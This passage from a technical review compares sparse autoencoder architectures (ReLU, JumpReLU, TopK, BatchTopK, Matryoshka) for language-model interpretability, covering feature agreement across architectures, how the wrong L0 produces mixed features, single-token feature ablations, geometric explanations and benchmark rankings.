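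There is no second TopK SAE to compare with, so it's hard to say whether 0.30 is low. Two TopK runs averaged about 0.8 in Song and colleagues' experiments, but those experiments covered whole dictionaries on other models. The SAEs may also have fitted the activations too poorly to agree closely, since the main one left about 52% of the variance unexplained.

### Sparsity changed along with the architecture

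The TopK SAE had an L0 of 32, while the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had L0 values above 5,000. If those two also had 12,288 features, more than 40% of the dictionary was active at once, or over three active features for every dimension of the activation. An SAE with that many active features can reconstruct an activation in many ways, and little constrains its features to represent anything specific.

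The near-random match between the two groups could come from the architecture or from the sparsity, because all the SAEs that select the largest activations were sparse and both that use thresholds were dense. Without a sparse ReLU or dense TopK SAE, the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Du and colleagues attribute the poor match to density and limit their claims about identical features to the sparse SAEs.

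The 0.81 figure has a similar problem, because Du and colleagues may have trained nearly the same SAE twice. A JumpReLU SAE with thresholds close to zero is almost a ReLU SAE. They describe both their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs as L1 variants, although the original JumpReLU design penalises the number of active features.

Their broader finding held in all five SAEs, where formatting features became more active and features for the content of the problems became less active. A conclusion about kinds of features can apparently hold across architectures even if the individual features don't match.

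SAEs suitable for a fairer comparison already exist. Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs on three models, with the same widths and target L0 values (80 and 160). They compared each SAE only with a longer-trained version of itself, but the saved weights are enough to compare decoder directions across architectures. A second seed of each architecture would provide the baseline.

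### Why the wrong L0 gives the wrong features

*Sparse but Wrong*, which first appeared in August 2025, shows that sparsity can change the features themselves as well as how many are active. Suppose half of all activations contain only property A, and the other half contain both A and B. Both properties have strength 1 and perpendicular directions, and the SAE can use only one feature at a time. These are the squared errors for two possible decoder directions:

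| Decoder direction | A alone | A and B together | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Halfway between A and B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The mixed direction has half the error, so training favours it even though it represents neither property correctly. The paper proves a more general version of this result for a simplified TopK SAE with perpendicular true features. If some inputs contain more properties than the SAE can use, a small step away from the correct dictionary reduces the error, so training would move away from that dictionary even if it started there.

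The same thing happened in a larger test with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 5 reached a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. Every feature in the trained SAE was a mixture. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many features were still correct. When two properties rarely occur together, a feature for one includes a negative amount of the other.

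Two SAEs with the same architecture but different L0 values can therefore learn different mixtures, which lowers the cosine similarity between their features. Two architectures with the same L0 could also learn the same wrong mixture, because the mixing follows correlations in the data. Matching L0 makes the comparison fairer, but a close match between features wouldn't prove that they are the model's own.

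The paper also compares BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with L0 values from about 10 to the thousands. It uses the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions within one dictionary as a sign of mixing. At low L0, the two architectures behaved similarly, with high cosine similarity and poor concept prediction. Cosine similarity was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Above those values, JumpReLU deteriorated much less than BatchTopK.

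A likely reason is that BatchTopK uses one threshold for every feature. At a high L0, some features may be active too often and others still too rarely. JumpReLU can set a suitable threshold for each feature, and its thresholds did vary more as L0 rose. The paper presents this explanation as a suspicion and doesn't test it directly. Either way, the size of the difference between the two architectures depends on the L0.

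The right L0 for this layer seems to be around 200 to 250, while most of the public SAEs in the paper's survey have an L0 below 100. This estimate is rough because the cosine can stay nearly flat over a wide range. If it is correct, many of the SAEs that researchers have used to study tasks contain mixed features, whatever their architecture.

### Matching features by token

Some features respond almost entirely to one token, which gives another way to match them. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* looked for decoder directions that align closely with the model's input vector for one token and much less with the vectors for other tokens. In layers 0 to 24 of Gemma-2-2B, it found 2,525 such features in Google's JumpReLU SAEs and 4,574 in BatchTopK SAEs from a community collection.

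Only 473 pairs of features represented the same token at the same layer, about 19% of the JumpReLU features and 10% of the BatchTopK features. The true overlap is probably higher, because the search accepted at most 1% of each dictionary and could have narrowly excluded many counterparts. The BatchTopK SAEs also had twice as many features.

Even matched features can have quite different effects. The JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs both have a layer 22 feature for "al", as in "et al." Ablating the feature lowered the token's logit by 0.38 in the JumpReLU SAE and by 2.72 in the BatchTopK SAE.

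To find out whether the architecture causes such differences, the study made a second comparison, between TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with the same width and a similar training recipe. It measured how many places the token fell in the model's ranking of possible next tokens:

| SAEs compared | Matched pairs | Average fall in rank |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK and Google's JumpReLU, in two Gemma models | 627 | 278 and 196 |
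| TopK and JumpReLU, same width and similar recipe, layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B | 142 | 200 and 311 |

JumpReLU features did less damage in the first comparison and more in the second. The study concludes that the sparsity rule alone can't explain the differences between the collections, which leaves the training recipe as a possible explanation.

But this isn't quite a reversal of one result, since TopK and BatchTopK are different rules and the second comparison covers a single early layer. The direction also depends on the measure. These are the average drops in the token's logit at layer 1:

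| L0 | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or 26 | 0.152 | 0.039 |
| 100 or 95 | 0.036 | 0.043 |

By this measure, ablating a TopK feature did about four times as much damage at the lower L0, and the two were nearly equal at the higher L0. These averages cover all the single-token features in each SAE, not just the matched pairs, so they don't directly contradict the ranking result. They show that a comparison at one L0 can be misleading, even with the same width and a similar recipe.

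The evidence that the training recipe matters is more direct. At layer 1, the study compared two JumpReLU SAEs of similar width, one from Google and one from the community. Although they share a sparsity rule, the median damage from ablation was roughly three times as large in the community SAE. This could be partly because Google's decoder directions all have length one, while the community SAE's can have any length.

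Changing what an SAE is trained to reconstruct can have an even larger effect. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE that used 593 features for a cluster around one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output and the activations of later layers used two. Anyone comparing ReLU and TopK SAEs from different developers could easily attribute differences like these to the architecture.

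### How each rule could affect reuse

The sparsity rules give some reasons to expect different features and different amounts of overlap between tasks, but most of these reasons are still conjecture.

**Shrinkage under L1.** Zhu and colleagues show that the activation functions correspond to different penalties. For a single pre-activation $u$, the activation $z \geq 0$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(z-u)^2 + \lambda z$$

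is $u - \lambda$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, an activation of 5 becomes 4 and one of 1.5 becomes 0.5. The strong feature loses a fifth of its strength and the weak one loses two-thirds. If the penalty counts active features instead, an activation either keeps its full value or becomes zero.

An L1 penalty makes an SAE less likely to learn weak features. The stronger features that remain might be more general and appear in more tasks. There is good evidence that an L1 penalty makes features more likely to reappear when the SAE is retrained, but not that it makes tasks share more features. In Hoang and colleagues' experiment, the maximum overlap between in-context tasks was lowest for the ReLU SAE, although its L0 is unknown.

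TopK keeps the same number of features on every token, which could raise or lower the apparent overlap between tasks. With $k = 40$, a token that needs 10 features still gets 40, and a token that needs 60 loses 20. If the 30 extra features are much the same on every simple token, two unrelated tasks will appear to share them. On a complicated token, a feature can be dropped because 40 others are stronger, and then two tasks may appear not to share a feature that is relevant to both.

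BatchTopK shares its quota across the batch, so simple tokens no longer need the extra features and this source of false overlap should shrink. But tasks that end on complicated tokens may get larger feature sets than tasks that end on simple ones, and unequal sizes limit how high the IoU can be. The single threshold also makes features that are always weakly active less likely to count, even if they are consistent across tasks.

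**Nested prefixes under Matryoshka.** The nested loss is meant to make the first features general, so many tasks could share them. If this increases overlap between tasks, the shared features should be concentrated near the start of the dictionary. Hoang and colleagues could check this by looking at the index numbers of the eight Matryoshka features that word content shares with translation.

### What the geometry predicts

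*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation for why architectures might find different features. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. A TopK feature is active where its pre-activation is among the k largest, so its active region can have a more complicated shape. However, TopK uses the same number of active features for every concept, regardless of how many dimensions the concept takes up.

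The first test used artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had a feature that identified one cluster perfectly, with an F1 score of 1 (F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms). For a cluster that no straight line could separate from the others, their best score was about 0.5. TopK SAEs did somewhat poorly on both clusters.

Another test used five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained at least 80% of the variance in a cluster only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more features for the clusters with more dimensions and reached 80% for nearly all of them.

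Hindupur and colleagues conclude that SAEs are not interchangeable, and that changing the architecture can reveal some concepts and hide others. Their artificial tests support this. They also found differences in a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar and in a vision model, but they didn't test a large language model or match individual features between SAEs. Separating concepts with a flat boundary is also unusually hard in two dimensions, and the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B leave much more room to do it.

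The theory doesn't explain Du and colleagues' results very well either. After training, a BatchTopK SAE normally uses a fixed threshold, so each of its features is active on one side of a flat boundary, like a JumpReLU feature. If these boundaries determined which features an SAE learns, BatchTopK should resemble JumpReLU at least as much as TopK. In their comparison, it matched TopK and Matryoshka better than it matched JumpReLU, which fits an explanation based on L0. This evidence is only suggestive, because TopK and BatchTopK are also similar during training.

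Even if all these SAE architectures agreed, they could all miss the same concept because they share an assumption. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) notes that ordinary SAEs assume concepts are directions, while other methods treat concepts as points and reconstruct an activation as a weighted average of those points.

### Benchmark scores

Karvonen and colleagues compared architectures by how useful they are, using eight kinds of test. These are the main results for the five architectures at the largest width, about 65,000 features, in Gemma-2-2B:

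| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions, at an L0 below 100 | BatchTopK is best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and ReLU |
| Avoiding absorption and separating concepts, mostly at an L0 of 40 to 200 | Matryoshka is best |
| Predicting a concept from one feature, at any L0 | ReLU is best overall, but only with an L0 above 200 |

One test of separation starts with a classifier that is meant to identify people's professions but has also learned to rely on gender. The researchers ablate 20 features to remove gender's influence, which works well if a few features represent gender and nothing else. Most architectures got worse as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while Matryoshka generally improved. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split concepts into too many pieces and that Matryoshka's nested loss prevents this.

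The ranking doesn't always hold. Matryoshka often loses its lead at an L0 above 200, and its advantage on the gender test doesn't appear in the smaller Pythia-160M. Differences in how well SAEs preserve the model's predictions also mostly disappear at an L0 between 100 and 500, although ReLU still does worse. The task and the L0 matter as much as the architecture when choosing an SAE.

Two SAEs can get similar scores with different features. Suppose a test scores each SAE on the feature that best identifies texts about sport. One SAE's best feature misses tennis and another's misses golf. If the two sports are equally common in the test, both SAEs get the same score. The score also depends only on the features that best fit the test's list of concepts, so tens of thousands of others could be completely different. Reconstruction tests use the whole dictionary, but different sets of directions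 can reconstruct the same activations equally well.

Two SAEs can also score differently even if their features are the same. A ReLU SAE could have exactly the same decoder directions as a TopK SAE and still reconstruct the model's activations less accurately, because the L1 penalty makes its feature activations too small.

Counting features of a certain kind can be just as misleading. The single-token study searched Karvonen and colleagues' SAEs with about 16,000 features and found 150 single-token features in the TopK SAE, 156 in BatchTopK, 157 in JumpReLU, and 162 each in ReLU and Matryoshka. The study takes this as a sign that the sparsity rule makes little difference. But the search could accept at most 1% of a dictionary, or about 164 features, so the counts were bound to be similar if most candidates passed the other checks. The counts also don't show whether the five SAEs have features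 for the same tokens.
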